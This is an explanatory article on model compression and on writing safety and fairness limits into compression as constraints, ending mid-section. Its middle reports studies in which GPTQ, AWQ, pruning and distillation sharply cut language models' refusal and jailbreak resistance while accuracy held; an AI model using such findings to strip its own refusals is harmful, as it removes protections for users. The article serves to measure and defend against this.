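# Safety and fairness as explicit constraints in model compression and distillation

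## What compression changes in a model and why behaviour may not survive

Model compression means making a trained model smaller or reducing the computation it needs to run. A neural network keeps what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that multiply the signals passing through it. A language model with eight billion weights takes 16 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits per weight, which is more than most phones and many graphics cards can hold. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. Pruning removes weights. Distillation trains a new model, usually a smaller one, to imitate the old one.

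Engineers mostly judge a compressed model by its average accuracy on standard tests, or by how closely its outputs match the original's. Users may also depend on other behaviours. A chatbot should refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent, and a skin-lesion classifier should work on both light and dark skin. Developers work to train these behaviours in, then tend to assume that compression will preserve them. They could instead write a limit into the compression problem, such as "at most 2% of harmful requests answered", and accept only a model that meets it. Whether that is worth the effort depends on how well compression methods preserve these behaviours without it.

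### What each method minimizes

*any4* (2025) describes standard quantization as two steps, scaling and then rounding. Four bits allow 16 codes, and a symmetric scheme uses the whole numbers from −7 to 7. If the largest weight in a group is 0.70, the quantizer divides every weight in the group by a shared scale of 0.70 / 7 = 0.10 and rounds the result. A weight of 0.234 becomes 2.34, then 2. When the model runs, it multiplies the code by the scale and gets 0.20, an error of 0.034, or about 15% of the weight. A weight of 0.04 in the same group becomes zero. With 8 bits, the codes run from −127 to 127, and the weight of 0.234 comes back as 0.2315, an error of about 1%.

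One unusually large weight widens the spacing of the quantisation grid for every weight that shares its scale, so most 4-bit methods give each run of 64 or 128 weights its own scale. The grid can also be unevenly spaced. *AAAC* (2026) treats it as a lookup table, used both to assign each weight's code and to restore its value.

Rounding to the nearest grid point minimizes the squared distance between old and new weights, ‖w − ŵ‖². The better-known methods for language models instead reduce the error in each layer's output, usually called reconstruction error. *Quantization Meets Reasoning* (2025) describes GPTQ as a least-squares method that looks for quantized weights Ŵ that keep ‖WX − ŴX‖² small, where X holds the layer's inputs on a small calibration set of example texts. After rounding one block of weights, GPTQ adjusts the remaining ones to compensate. *Mixed-Precision Quantization for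 Language Models* (2025) describes AWQ, which multiplies the most important weight channels by a factor before rounding and divides the corresponding inputs by the same factor. This scaling leaves the product of weights and inputs unchanged, but rounding does less damage to those channels.

Magnitude pruning sets the weights with the smallest absolute values to zero. At 50% sparsity, the group 0.70, −0.31, 0.234, 0.04 becomes 0.70, −0.31, 0, 0. The aim is to minimize the loss L(w), or training error, subject to ‖w‖₀ ≤ κ, where ‖w‖₀ is the number of nonzero weights and κ is the maximum allowed. Dropping the smallest weights only approximates this, because it finds the sparse set of weights nearest to the original, which may not have the lowest loss. Developers therefore often retrain the model afterwards.

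In distillation, a student model learns from a teacher's whole output distribution. If the teacher assigns probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to three possible next words, the student is trained to match all three. Training usually minimises the average of KL(p_teacher(·|x) ‖ p_student(·|x)) over training inputs x. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are equal. The training inputs need not include anything harmful, and *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that distilling on harmless tasks can weaken the student's existing refusal behaviour.

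### How an average hides a reversal

All of these objectives sum errors over weights or inputs, and an input that is rare in the data contributes little to the total. Suppose 1% of the prompts in a test set are harmful. The original model answers 80% of the ordinary prompts correctly and refuses every harmful one, so its average score is 0.99 × 0.80 + 0.01 × 1 = 80.2%. A compressed copy refuses none of the harmful prompts. If nothing else changes, it scores 79.2%, a drop that most engineers would accept for a model that needs a quarter of the memory. If it also gains one percentage point on the ordinary prompts, it scores 80.19%, so the average barely changes despite the lost refusals.

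Measuring closeness to the original model does not remove the problem. Suppose 1% of prompts are harmful, and copy A has a KL divergence of 0.02 on ordinary prompts and 2 on harmful ones, for an average of about 0.04. Copy B has a divergence of 0.05 on every prompt. A has the lower average even though its behaviour has changed on the harmful prompts, which are the ones that matter for safety. Because KL divergence is never negative, an overall average of at most ε guarantees only that the average divergence on a share π of the inputs is at most ε/π. For a 1% share, that limit is a hundred times the reported average. There is no guarantee for prompts that are absent from the calibration set.

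An average can hide changes because they are rare or because they cancel out. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) compared language models before and after compression with six quantization schemes on seven tasks. Accuracy stayed within 2% of the original, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped from right to wrong or from wrong to right, in roughly equal numbers. They argue that answers flip when the model's two best options are nearly tied, which is more common when its answer is wrong. Wrong answers are therefore more likely to change, but only some of them become right, so the total barely changes. Dutta and colleagues concluded that developers should report distance from the original model (flips or KL divergence) alongside accuracy.

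### What happened to refusals in practice

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tests whether a model that keeps its quality after compression also keeps its safety. It covers 51 combinations of model and number format, using six language models from four families, none above the 7-billion-parameter class. The formats included AWQ and GPTQ at 4 bits and seven precision levels of GGUF, a file format popular for running models on personal computers. Each combination was tested for quality, with measures including BERTScore (similarity to a reference text), and for safety, with measures including refusal of harmful requests.

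Kadadekar called a combination a "hidden danger" when quality stayed within 2 percentage points of the baseline, or improved, while the refusal rate fell by at least 10 points. Nine combinations met that definition, and a tenth met a looser one that allowed quality to fall by up to 5 points. Seven of the nine were among the eleven AWQ and GPTQ copies. The worst was Llama-3.2-1B under GPTQ, whose BERTScore rose by 8.5 points while its refusal rate fell by 68 points. A gain that large from rounding is doubtful, and may reflect how BERTScore works more than any change in the model's quality. In Llama-3.2-3B, GPTQ left BERTScore unchanged but lowered the refusal rate by 21 points.

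By contrast, none of the 16 combinations at the GGUF levels Q8_0, Q6_K and Q5_K_M, which use roughly eight, six and five bits, was a hidden danger or failed the study's deployment checks. The largest change in refusals at those levels, as labelled by a judge model, was 2.7 points. The largest change was also 2.7 points at the 4-bit level, Q4_K_M, though one of six copies failed the checks, either on other grounds alone or on refusals combined with other grounds. AWQ and GPTQ store weights in about as many bits as Q4_K_M, but the same judge recorded changes of up to 57 and 51 points for them, so the number of bits alone evidently does not determine how much refusals change.

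The labels are somewhat uncertain because both judges in the study were language models. The second, Claude Sonnet 4, relabelled 11,470 answers and agreed with the first on 89.9%. Its labels did not change the classification of any of the ten dangerous combinations. Kadadekar also looked for a warning sign inside the models, using the direction in a model's internal activity that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. In every AWQ and GPTQ copy, this direction stayed almost parallel to the original's (a cosine above 0.97), even in copies that had mostly stopped refusing. A behavioural screen that tracks how the opening words of refusals drift did better and needs less computation. It flagged all ten dangerous combinations and passed 23 of the 45 compressed copies as low-risk, but Kadadekar set its weights and cut-offs on those same copies, so its accuracy elsewhere is unknown.

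*UNICOMP*, by von Rad, Cao and Geiger, is a broader comparison of seven pruning, quantization and distillation methods on more than 40 datasets, with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B as the main models. Across 17 pairs of model and method, von Rad and colleagues ranked the compressed models by how much general performance they retained and by how much safety they retained. There was almost no correlation between the two rankings (−0.04). The rank correlation with general performance was 0.36 for fairness and 0.33 for privacy. Neither was statistically significant, but a modest correlation could easily go undetected with only 17 pairs. Truthfulness, robustness and ethics correlated strongly with general performance, at 0.73 to 0.90.

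The table shows some of the individual results. "Knowledge" is the copy's score on factual tests as a share of the original's. The jailbreak score measures resistance to prompts that disguise a harmful request, and the misuse score measures refusal of openly malicious ones. Higher is better throughout.

| Model and method | Knowledge | Jailbreak | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 100 | 86.97 | 86.97 |
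| SmoothQuant, 8-bit | 97.19 | 92.36 | 87.31 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 99.78 | 77.85 | 87.14 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 99.92 | 37.00 | 88.67 |
| Wanda pruning, 50% | 83.66 | 90.97 | 77.85 |
| Minitron-Depth distillation, 50% | 92.25 | 87.90 | 35.95 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, original | 100 | 86.97 | 90.97 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 98.98 | 77.85 | 89.35 |
| Wanda pruning, 50% | 90.36 | 35.00 | 85.86 |
| Low-Rank Clone distillation, 43% | 91.94 | 35.00 | 81.18 |

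GPTQ preserved 99.9% of Llama's factual knowledge but more than halved its resistance to jailbreaks, while SmoothQuant lost a little knowledge and left the model slightly more resistant than the original. Wanda, a pruning method that scores each weight using the size of its typical input, left Llama's jailbreak score intact but severely reduced Qwen's. The distilled Minitron model kept its resistance to disguised harmful requests but not to plain ones. The combined safety score obscures these differences because it is an average. It puts the GPTQ copy of Llama at 84% of the original and the Minitron copy at 86%.

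The jailbreak column is the least reliable part of the table. When von Rad and colleagues checked the automatic classifier against human labels, the two agreed on only 8 of the 13 jailbreak examples (61.5%). Some different methods also have identical scores to two decimal places, such as the two values of 35.00, which is odd for a test with 1,300 prompts. The 37.00 is therefore too uncertain to quote as a precise measurement, though the general picture does not depend on any single cell.

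An experiment in the same study suggests that the choice of calibration data may be one cause. Pruning methods such as SparseGPT use these data, by default ordinary web text, to choose what to remove. When Von Rad and colleagues used mathematics and science questions instead, a pruned Llama-3.1-8B's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 37% to 55%. Pruning apparently preserves more of the abilities that the calibration data require. Quantized models did not improve significantly with the same change, so this may not apply to them.

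Compression does not always make a model less safe. In *Jagged Robustness*, Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026) tested Qwen3-4B in several formats on 300 prompts. The original complied with 14.7% of unsafe requests, the 8-bit copy with 13.3%, the AWQ copy with 11.0% and a plainer 4-bit copy with 19.0%. With 300 prompts, differences of this size could be due to chance. In the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, plain 4-bit rounding raised compliance from 57% to 78%, but 42% of the answers were repetitive nonsense, and it is unclear whether a judge's verdicts on those are meaningful. *Silent Alarm* (2026) notes that quantization can weaken a model's tendency to refuse or accidentally strengthen it. More refusals are not necessarily an improvement, since some of the additional ones may be of harmless requests.

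The threshold also varies by model. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) reports that when developers quantize the cache that holds a language model's working memory of a conversation, refusals collapse at 6 bits in one model family and only at 2 bits in another. Compression can also damage behaviour other than refusals. For example, a pruned image classifier can lose far more accuracy on one group of people than on the rest.

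### Size, closeness and behaviour

The idea of treating compression as a problem with constraints is not new. Carreira-Perpiñán (2017), in *Model compression as constrained optimization, with application to neural nets. Part I*, wrote it as

minimize L(w) subject to w = Δ(Θ).

Here w is the full set of weights, Θ is a smaller description of them, and Δ is the rule that reconstructs the weights from Θ. In quantization, Θ contains a short codebook of permitted values and records which value each weight takes. The constraint requires w to be a set of weights that Δ can produce from some Θ. Rounding a trained network's weights to permitted values meets this requirement but ignores the effect on the loss, so the rounded network is generally not the best one that satisfies the constraint.

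The proposed algorithm therefore alternates between two steps. A learning step trains ordinary, unrounded weights on the task while pulling them towards the current compressed version. A compression step then finds the compressed version nearest to the new weights. The pull grows stronger until the weights and their compressed version coincide. *Model compression as constrained optimization, with application to neural nets. Part II* (Carreira-Perpiñán and Idelbayev, 2017) develops this algorithm for quantization, where the compression step with a learned codebook is k-means clustering of the weights.

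This is a true constraint, but it restricts only the form of the weights and therefore the model's size. The formulation accounts for the model's behaviour only through L, an average loss. A network can satisfy w = Δ(Θ) exactly and still answer every harmful request it receives. Carreira-Perpiñán allows additional constraints, but the examples given also concern the weights, such as requiring them to be nonnegative.

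A developer can also require the compressed model to stay close to the original, for example by limiting average KL divergence to 0.05. A strict enough limit on every input would preserve the original's behaviour, including its faults. A realistic limit on the average is much looser, and distance from the original does not show whether the changed decisions mattered. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, compared two pruned copies of Gemma-3-4B that had the same KL divergence from the original and changed nearly the same share of its word choices. The copy pruned by magnitude lost 33.3 points of accuracy, while the copy pruned with Wanda gained 4.8.

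A behavioural constraint names the thing that matters and sets a level for it: H(w) ≤ ε, where H might be the share of harmful requests answered, or the accuracy lost by the worst-off group, and ε is the tolerance. The paper titles and abstracts in this field use the word "constraint" loosely, so it is worth fixing what a developer can do about H while compressing a model:

- Leave it alone, and minimize L(w) over the models of the permitted size.
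- Penalize it, and minimize L(w) + λH(w) with a weight λ chosen in advance.
- Constrain it, and minimize L(w) among the models for which H(w) ≤ ε.
- Test it afterwards, by compressing without regard to H, measuring H on the result, and rejecting the model if it exceeds ε.

Suppose compression could produce either of two models. Model A has a loss of 1.00 and answers 1% of harmful requests, while model B has a loss of 0.95 and answers 5%. Minimising loss alone selects B. Adding a penalty of λ times the fraction of harmful requests answered still selects B when λ = 1, since 0.95 + 0.05 is less than 1.00 + 0.01, but selects A when λ = 2. The developer could not have predicted this from the values of λ alone. A constraint that the model answer at most 2% of harmful requests selects A, however low B's loss is. Testing against the same limit after compression would reject B, but if B is the only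 model produced, the developer has nothing to deploy.

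## Constraints, fixed penalties and what the theory guarantees

A developer who wants compression to aim at the limit from the start has to solve the constrained problem itself. With f for the task loss and g for the behaviour under constraint (L and H in the previous section), it is

minimize f(w) subject to g(w) ≤ ε,

with one such limit for each requirement.

Limits on a model's form are comparatively easy to enforce, because moving a model to the nearest one that meets them takes little computation. For a 4-bit format, this is done by rounding. Limits on behaviour are harder to enforce because, as Elenter, Chamon and Ribeiro (2024) point out in *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems*, there is no straightforward way to project a network onto the set of fair networks. Researchers who constrain neural networks therefore mostly use Lagrange multipliers.

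### Primal-dual training

The Lagrangian combines the loss and the constraint in one expression:

L(w, λ) = f(w) + λ(g(w) − ε), with λ ≥ 0.

The method minimizes L over the weights and maximizes it over the multiplier λ. If g(w) exceeds ε, a larger λ makes L as large as one likes, so weights that break the limit cannot be the answer. Primal-dual training alternates between two updates:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(g(w) − ε))

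w ← w − s∇(f(w) + λg(w))

Here ∇ is the gradient (the direction of steepest increase), s is the usual learning rate, and η is the dual step size, which sets how fast the multiplier changes.

Suppose the limit is 2% of harmful requests answered, η is 10 and λ starts at zero. The model currently answers 7%, so λ becomes 0 + 10 × 0.05 = 0.5, and the next weight updates reduce f + 0.5g instead of f alone. The rate falls to 4%, still too high, so λ rises to 0.5 + 10 × 0.02 = 0.7. The rate then drops to 1%, below the limit, so λ falls to 0.7 − 10 × 0.01 = 0.6, which gives the task loss more relative weight. λ stops changing when the rate is exactly 2%, or when λ is zero and the model meets the limit without the penalty.

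The multiplier update uses only the value of g, so a developer can compute g by counting harmful answers. The weight update needs a gradient, which a count does not have, so it uses a surrogate such as the average probability the model gives to a harmful answer.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) observe in *Position* that a fixed penalty is the same procedure with η = 0. The weight λ stays at its starting value, and ε has no effect on training because subtracting a constant does not change the gradient.

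The final multiplier measures how much loosening the limit slightly would lower the task loss. If it is 0.6, loosening the limit by one percentage point would lower the loss by about 0.006. Some quantization methods use multipliers in this way to find the layers most sensitive to rounding.

If no model of the permitted size can answer fewer than 3% of harmful requests, every update adds at least 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 to the multiplier. The multiplier reaches 100 within 1,000 updates, and the constraint then far outweighs the task loss. Ramirez and colleagues treat a multiplier that never stops growing as a sign that no model can satisfy the constraint.

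A large multiplier alone is weaker evidence. In *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses*, Chamon, Paternain and colleagues (2021) trained an image classifier with a limit on its loss on adversarially altered images. The multiplier rose above 200 early in training and ended between 0 and 0.5. They also derive an upper bound on the sum of the optimal multipliers, which is B/ξ if losses lie between 0 and B and some model meets every limit with slack ξ. With losses between 0 and 1 and one percentage point of slack, the bound is 100.

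### Solutions that no penalty can reach

The previous section compared model A, with a loss of 1.00 and 1% of harmful requests answered, and model B, with 0.95 and 5%. A third model, C, has a loss of 0.99 and answers 2%. A limit of 2% selects C, because C has the lowest loss of the models that meet it. No value of the penalty weight λ selects C, because C has a lower penalized loss than A only if λ is below 1, and a lower one than B only if λ is above 1.33. On a graph of loss against harm, C lies slightly above the straight line from A to B, and minimizing a weighted sum of the two never selects a point above that line.

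If the problem is convex (roughly, bowl-shaped), there are no such points, and a penalty equal to the right multiplier recovers the constrained solution. Neural networks are not convex. Ramirez and colleagues use a small example to show what can go wrong:

minimize cos x subject to sin x ≤ ε, for x between 0 and π/2.

Since cos x falls as x grows, the solution is the largest x allowed, which is arcsin ε. For ε = 0.6, that is x = 0.644, where cos x = 0.8. The penalized version minimizes cos x + c sin x, which is concave on the interval, so its minimum is always at an endpoint. The penalized objective equals 1 at x = 0 and c at x = π/2, so the endpoints tie when c = 1. Any c below 1 gives x = π/2, where sin x = 1 and the constraint is violated. Any c above 1 gives x = 0, which satisfies the constraint by far more than necessary and has the worst possible value of the original objective.

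Knowing the correct multiplier does not help. For ε = 0.6 the multiplier is ε/√(1 − ε²) = 0.75, and with c = 0.75 the penalized objective equals 1.25 at the solution, compared with 1 and 0.75 at the ends. The solution maximizes the penalized objective, so minimizing that objective does not find it.

Plain descent-ascent fails for the same reason. Even when λ has the right value, each descent step moves x away from the solution. The multiplier changes only after the violation has built up, and then pushes x too far back. Ramirez and colleagues report that, depending on ε, the method either oscillates around the solution or gets stuck at an end of the interval.

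Adding damping to the multiplier update fixes this:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(gₜ − ε) + ω(gₜ − gₜ₋₁))

The new term depends on the change in g since the last step. While a violation is shrinking, the term is negative and slows the multiplier's rise, which prevents an overshoot. Engineers call this proportional-integral (PI) control. Starting from x = 0.5 and λ = 0, with η = 0.3 and ω = 12, the damped method reached arcsin ε within 1,000 steps at every tolerance that Ramirez and colleagues tried, from 0.1 to 0.8.

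Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien (2025) prove in *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* that damping is equivalent to the older augmented Lagrangian method, which adds a squared penalty on violations with a coefficient that corresponds to ω. The squared term is zero at the solution, so it does not move the solution, but it adds upward curvature there. In the example with ε = 0.6, the Lagrangian has a curvature of −1.25 at the solution and the squared term adds 0.64ω. Any ω above about 1.95 therefore makes the total curvature positive, which changes the solution from a local maximum to a local minimum.

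For inequality constraints, Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien prove a weaker equivalence, in which the two methods converge to the same points but take different steps. The result also assumes a single gradient step on the weights between multiplier updates. With several steps, the guarantee for damping no longer holds, and they recommend using the augmented Lagrangian itself. A very large ω reduces oscillation but makes the problem numerically harder.

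### Evidence on tuning

Model C might be rare in practice. People more often complain that finding the right penalty takes too many training runs. Ramirez and colleagues measured this on a small network that classifies handwritten digits. They set a limit of 50% on its density, the share of weights left after pruning. They searched for a penalty by bisection, trying a value between the last one that was too low and the last one that was too high, and stopped once the density was within one percentage point of 50%.

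| Run | Penalty weight | Density (%) | Training accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 84.5 | 99.97 |
| 2 | 1 | 25.3 | 99.97 |
| 3 | 0.0316 | 68.1 | 99.96 |
| 4 | 0.178 | 54.2 | 100.00 |
| 5 | 0.422 | 39.0 | 100.00 |
| 6 | 0.274 | 46.9 | 99.99 |
| 7 | 0.221 | 50.5 | 99.99 |

The search took seven runs, whereas a constrained method needs one. The selected model is still half a point over the limit, which the stopping rule allowed. Ramirez and colleagues also say that overshooting the target reduces performance, but this table hardly supports that, since the network with a density of 25% is as accurate on its training data as the one with a density of 84%.

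Their other test shows the drawback of fixed penalties more clearly. A linear classifier had to separate 400 points into two classes while giving class 0 an average probability of at least 70%. They tried the same 20 values, from 0 to 100, first as penalty weights and then as dual step sizes. Fifteen of the step sizes brought the average to within a tenth of a point of 70%, with 84% accuracy. The five smallest did not, including zero, which leaves the multiplier unchanged. No penalty weight brought the average that close to 70%. Weights up to 1 left it between 50% and 54%, while the next value, 2.15, raised it to 75% and lowered accuracy to 74%.

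This comparison slightly understates how well penalties can work. In the successful constrained runs the multiplier settled at about 1.83, between two neighbouring penalty weights on the grid, and Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer search might well have found a weight that works. Still, a penalty weight has to be chosen far more precisely than a dual step size, which can be off by a factor of 10,000 without changing the answer.

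The final multipliers from a constrained run can also serve as fixed penalty weights. In *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization*, Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues (2024) reused multipliers this way, taking them from damped runs with a 30% density target. They call the outcome remarkable because a non-convex problem may have no optimal multipliers. In the same experiments, three undamped update rules first made the network much too sparse, and then its density drifted back towards the target.

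Gallego-Posada, Ramirez and colleagues ran the largest test in *Controlled Sparsity via Constrained Optimization*. They attached a gate to each neuron or feature map of an image classifier and limited the expected share of open gates. With a penalty, a ResNet18 network kept more than 80% of its gates open across several orders of magnitude of the penalty weight, then suddenly dropped below 40%. With constraints, they trained the larger ResNet50 on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, with a separate limit for each of 48 layers. Tuning 48 penalty weights at once by bisection would be impractical. Targets of 90%, 70%, 50% and 30% produced densities of 90.6%, 70.4%, 50.7% and 31.4%.

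All four are slightly too high. One likely cause is the dual restart, a shortcut that resets a multiplier to zero as soon as its constraint holds. This stops old violations from making the network sparser than necessary, but Gallego-Posada and colleagues acknowledge that it can leave the result a little over the limit. At a density of 50%, their network misclassified 27.9% of images, against 29.2% for magnitude pruning with 20 epochs of retraining. At 70%, magnitude pruning did better (26.1% against 27.0%), and it reaches any density by construction. But the constrained method lets a developer add a limit on something else, such as fairness, to the same problem.

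Density is easy to constrain because it depends only on the gates, and the training program can compute it exactly at every step. A refusal rate depends on the model's answers, so the program has to estimate it from a small batch of prompts. The noise in that estimate affects the multiplier, which may fluctuate instead of settling. The results on density therefore show that the method works at scale, but they are weaker evidence that it would keep a model within a behavioural limit.

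The extra computation per run is small. Constrained training took 5.68 seconds against 5.40 in the 70% task (5.2% more) and 8.30 minutes against 8.17 in the density task (1.6% more). Both differences are about as large as the ordinary variation between runs. But a constrained run may need more steps. In Chamon and colleagues' experiment on altered images, constrained training needed two to five times as many epochs as ordinary adversarial training, which could offset much of the computation saved by avoiding a search.

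### Learning under constraints

Training uses only a sample of users or prompts, so even a perfect solution to the constrained problem on that sample may violate the limit across the whole population. In learning theory, a method is "probably approximately correct" if, given enough examples, it is very likely to return a model whose expected loss is close to the best possible. *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning* (Chamon and Ribeiro, 2020) extended this definition to problems with constraints.

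Let P* be the lowest expected loss of any model that meets all the limits on the whole population. A class of models is probably approximately correct constrained (PACC) learnable if, for any margin α and failure probability δ, some finite number of examples is enough to find a model that with probability at least 1 − δ satisfies both

E[ℓ₀] ≤ P* + α and E[ℓᵢ] ≤ εᵢ + α for every constraint i.

E denotes an average over the population, ℓ₀ is the task loss, and ℓᵢ is the quantity that limit i constrains. With α = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and a limit of 2%, the method has at least a 95% chance of returning a model that answers at most 3% of harmful requests. A developer who needs 2% would have to train to a stricter limit. These limits apply to averages, but Chamon and Ribeiro also treat limits on individual examples, which raise separate problems for language models.

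Penalties have no comparable guarantee. Chamon and Ribeiro note that the classical theory covers only the penalized total, f + λg. Even if this total generalizes well, g can be higher on new data than in training, as long as f is lower.

Their first theorem states that any class learnable without constraints is also PACC learnable, by solving the constrained problem on the sample. The number of examples required grows at the same rate as without constraints, (d + log(1/δ))/α², where d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class is. Halving the margin α therefore requires four times as many examples.

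The 2021 paper qualifies this considerably with a counterexample. Two candidate models both satisfy two constraints on the whole population, but the better one meets them exactly. Its measured values vary slightly from sample to sample, and the example is built so that whenever a sample leaves slack in one constraint, the other is violated. Solving the constrained problem on the sample therefore rejects the better model almost every time, however large the sample. It is realistic for the best model to only just meet a limit, since developers usually want the lowest loss the limit permits.

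### The duality result

Chamon and colleagues therefore work with the dual problem, which minimizes the Lagrangian over the weights for each λ and then maximizes that minimum over λ. Its value D* is at most P*, and the difference P* − D* is the duality gap.

The duality gap in the cosine example is large. For ε = 0.6 and a given λ, the lowest value of cos x + λ(sin x − 0.6) is the smaller of 1 − 0.6λ, at x = 0, and 0.4λ, at x = π/2. That lowest value is largest at λ = 1, where both equal 0.4, but the true constrained minimum for a single x is 0.8. The 0.4 is the lowest average cosine for a random mixture of x values whose average sine is within the limit. The best mixture chooses x = π/2 with probability 0.6 and x = 0 with probability 0.4, which gives an average sine of 0.6 and an average cosine of 0.4.

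A sufficiently flexible deterministic classifier can replace a random mixture of two rules by applying one rule to some inputs and the other to the rest. Chamon and colleagues prove that the duality gap is zero if the class of functions allows any such combination, no single input has positive probability, and some model stays strictly within the limits. The losses need not be convex, so the result covers constraints on error rates.

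Real networks can only approximate this ideal class. For a network, the main theorem states that with high probability

|P* − D̂| ≤ (1 + Δ)(Mν + ζ),

where D̂ is the dual value computed from the sample. Three things determine the size of the error:

- **Sample size.** The sampling error ζ shrinks in proportion to 1/√N for N examples. Each constraint has its own N, so a limit on a small minority group has a larger error than a limit on the whole population.
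- **Difficulty of the requirement.** Δ is the size of the optimal multipliers, and it is large when the limits cost a lot of task performance.
- **Richness of the model class.** ν is the largest distance from any function in the ideal class to the nearest one that the network can represent. M converts this distance into loss.

With M = 1, ν = 0.01 and ζ = 0.02, the error is at most 0.045 for an easy requirement with Δ = 0.5 and at most 0.30 for a hard one with Δ = 9. By the same theorem, at least one of the models that minimize the Lagrangian at the best multipliers exceeds each limit by no more than that limit's ζ.

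These guarantees describe how the error behaves, but they are too loose to certify a model. Chamon and colleagues give a formula for ζ in terms of the VC dimension, d. For a modest class with d = 100, 10,000 examples, δ = 0.05 and losses between 0 and 1, ζ is about 0.32. That is far too large to certify a limit of 2%, and ζ is much larger still for networks with millions of weights.

### Getting one good model out of the dual problem

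The theorem guarantees that a suitable model exists among the minimizers, but does not identify it. Chamon and colleagues state that their convergence result concerns the value of the problem, and does not show that the model at the end of training comes close to meeting the limits. This is the problem of primal recovery, and it can be severe. In the cosine example, the minimizers at the best multiplier, λ = 1, are x = 0 and x = π/2. One leaves the whole allowance unused, the other breaks the limit, and neither is the actual solution.

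Elenter and colleagues observed the problem in training. They used COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, to train a model to predict reoffending, and limited how much its predictions could change when they altered a defendant's recorded gender or race. After accuracy settled, most constraints were each violated in 30% to 45% of iterations, and 85% of iterations violated at least one. A developer who stopped training at an arbitrary iteration would probably have ended up with a model that violated a constraint.

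Chamon and colleagues prove that picking a saved model at random for each prediction meets the limits on average. This largely defeats the purpose of compression, since a phone would have to store dozens of small models to replace one large one. Two identical requests could also receive different treatment.

Several partial solutions exist for a single model. Elenter and colleagues prove that if the losses are convex in the model's outputs and some other conditions hold, any model that minimizes the Lagrangian at the best multipliers has constraint values close to those of the ideal solution. The distance is at most a constant times √ν, which shrinks as the model class gets richer, so a model from a richer class comes closer to meeting its limits. In their COMPAS test, the final model was about as accurate and fair as the random mixture.

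*AL-CoLe* (Boero, Hounie and Ribeiro, 2025) uses the augmented Lagrangian and obtains a stronger result. The duality gap is zero for the network itself, ν drops out of the bound, and the sequence of models converges to one that meets the limits, so a developer can keep the last one. On COMPAS, the method cut the share of predictions that changed with the defendant's gender from 7.6% to 1.5%. However, the full guarantee requires the loss to be twice differentiable in the weights, which excludes networks whose weights can take only 16 values, and it imposes conditions on the solution that nobody can check in advance.

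The most recent analysis suggests that some of the difficulty is unavoidable. Rahimi, Pougkakiotis and Kalogerias (2026), in *Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes*, show that without convexity, solving the dual problem gives only an average of the constraint values of several near-optimal models, not those of any single model. They define the closure-realization gap, which measures how far this average can be from anything a single model achieves. The gap depends on the problem, not the algorithm, and more data does not reduce it. If the dual function is smooth at its maximum, the gap is zero and learning is exact. In the cosine example, the dual function has a sharp corner at λ = 1, where the solution switches from one minimizer to the other. The proofs cover kernel methods, whose models grow with the data, so the results do not carry over directly to a compressed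 network of fixed size.

### What compression may do to the bound

None of these theorems is specifically about compressed models, but they suggest that constraints become less dependable under compression, which is when developers most need them. Quantization and pruning reduce the set of functions a network can represent, so if ν is measured against a fixed set of ideal functions, as in Elenter and colleagues' analysis, it can only stay the same or grow. If ν grows fourfold, the √ν factor doubles, and so does the possible violation.

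The multipliers may add to this. Suppose the original model could answer as few as 1% of harmful requests, and the best compressed model could answer as few as 1.8%. With a limit of 2%, compression shrinks the slack ξ from 1 percentage point to 0.2 and raises the ceiling on the multipliers, B/ξ, from 100 to 500. If the best compressed model answers 2.5%, there is no slack, and the guarantees no longer apply.

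This is an inference, and there are reasons to be cautious about it. A smaller class needs fewer examples, so ζ falls even if ν rises. Chamon and colleagues measure ν against mixtures of the class's own models, and a smaller class has fewer mixtures to match, so by their definition ν need not rise. Even if the upper bound is looser, the actual violation may not be larger. The best evidence for the inference is an experiment in which Elenter and colleagues varied the capacity of their COMPAS model. The largest violation fell by up to a factor of ten as capacity grew. However, they varied capacity by mapping the input data to fewer dimensions, and using fewer bits or weights might have a different effect.

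### The case for penalties

Ramirez and colleagues confine their argument against fixed penalties to requirements that are not negotiable. They accept that penalties suit preferences with no natural threshold. For example, a developer who would like somewhat fewer rude answers, and would trade some accuracy for that, has no reason to invent a limit of 3.1%. Ramirez and colleagues also exempt classical penalty methods, which penalize only the amount by which a model exceeds a stated limit, because those methods keep the limit as part of the problem.

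Penalties are also simple. They need one loss function and a standard optimizer, and moderate tuning often gives an acceptable result. The basic Lagrangian method uses almost the same code and needs little more compute per step, but when it oscillates the developer has to add damping, which has its own settings. Ramirez and colleagues admit that constrained training does not yet work out of the box. If a compression run is short and there is only one requirement, seven runs with different penalties may be less trouble than learning a new method. Constrained training becomes more worthwhile when each run takes days or there are dozens of limits.

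The argument for constraints that depends least on the experiments is accountability. Raising a limit from 2% to 4% visibly relaxes the requirement. Lowering a penalty weight from 2 to 1 may have the same effect on the model, but it looks like routine tuning, and readers cannot detect it from a report that gives only the accuracy.

A constraint that holds in training can still fail on new data, as has happened with pruned image classifiers. Ramirez and colleagues fairly reply that penalties are no better in this respect, so the finished model needs testing under either approach. A limit of 2% is still more useful to an outside tester than a penalty weight of 2, because the tester can check whether the model meets it.

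## Quantization with a limit on the drift of each layer

Rounding blocks the gradient that training relies on. *Neural Networks with Quantization Constraints* (Hounie, Elenter and Ribeiro, 2022) gets around this by requiring a quantized network to stay within a stated distance of an unrounded one, both at the output and at each layer. These are true constraints, with tolerances and multipliers, but they limit the distance between the two networks rather than behaviour.

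### Training around the rounding step

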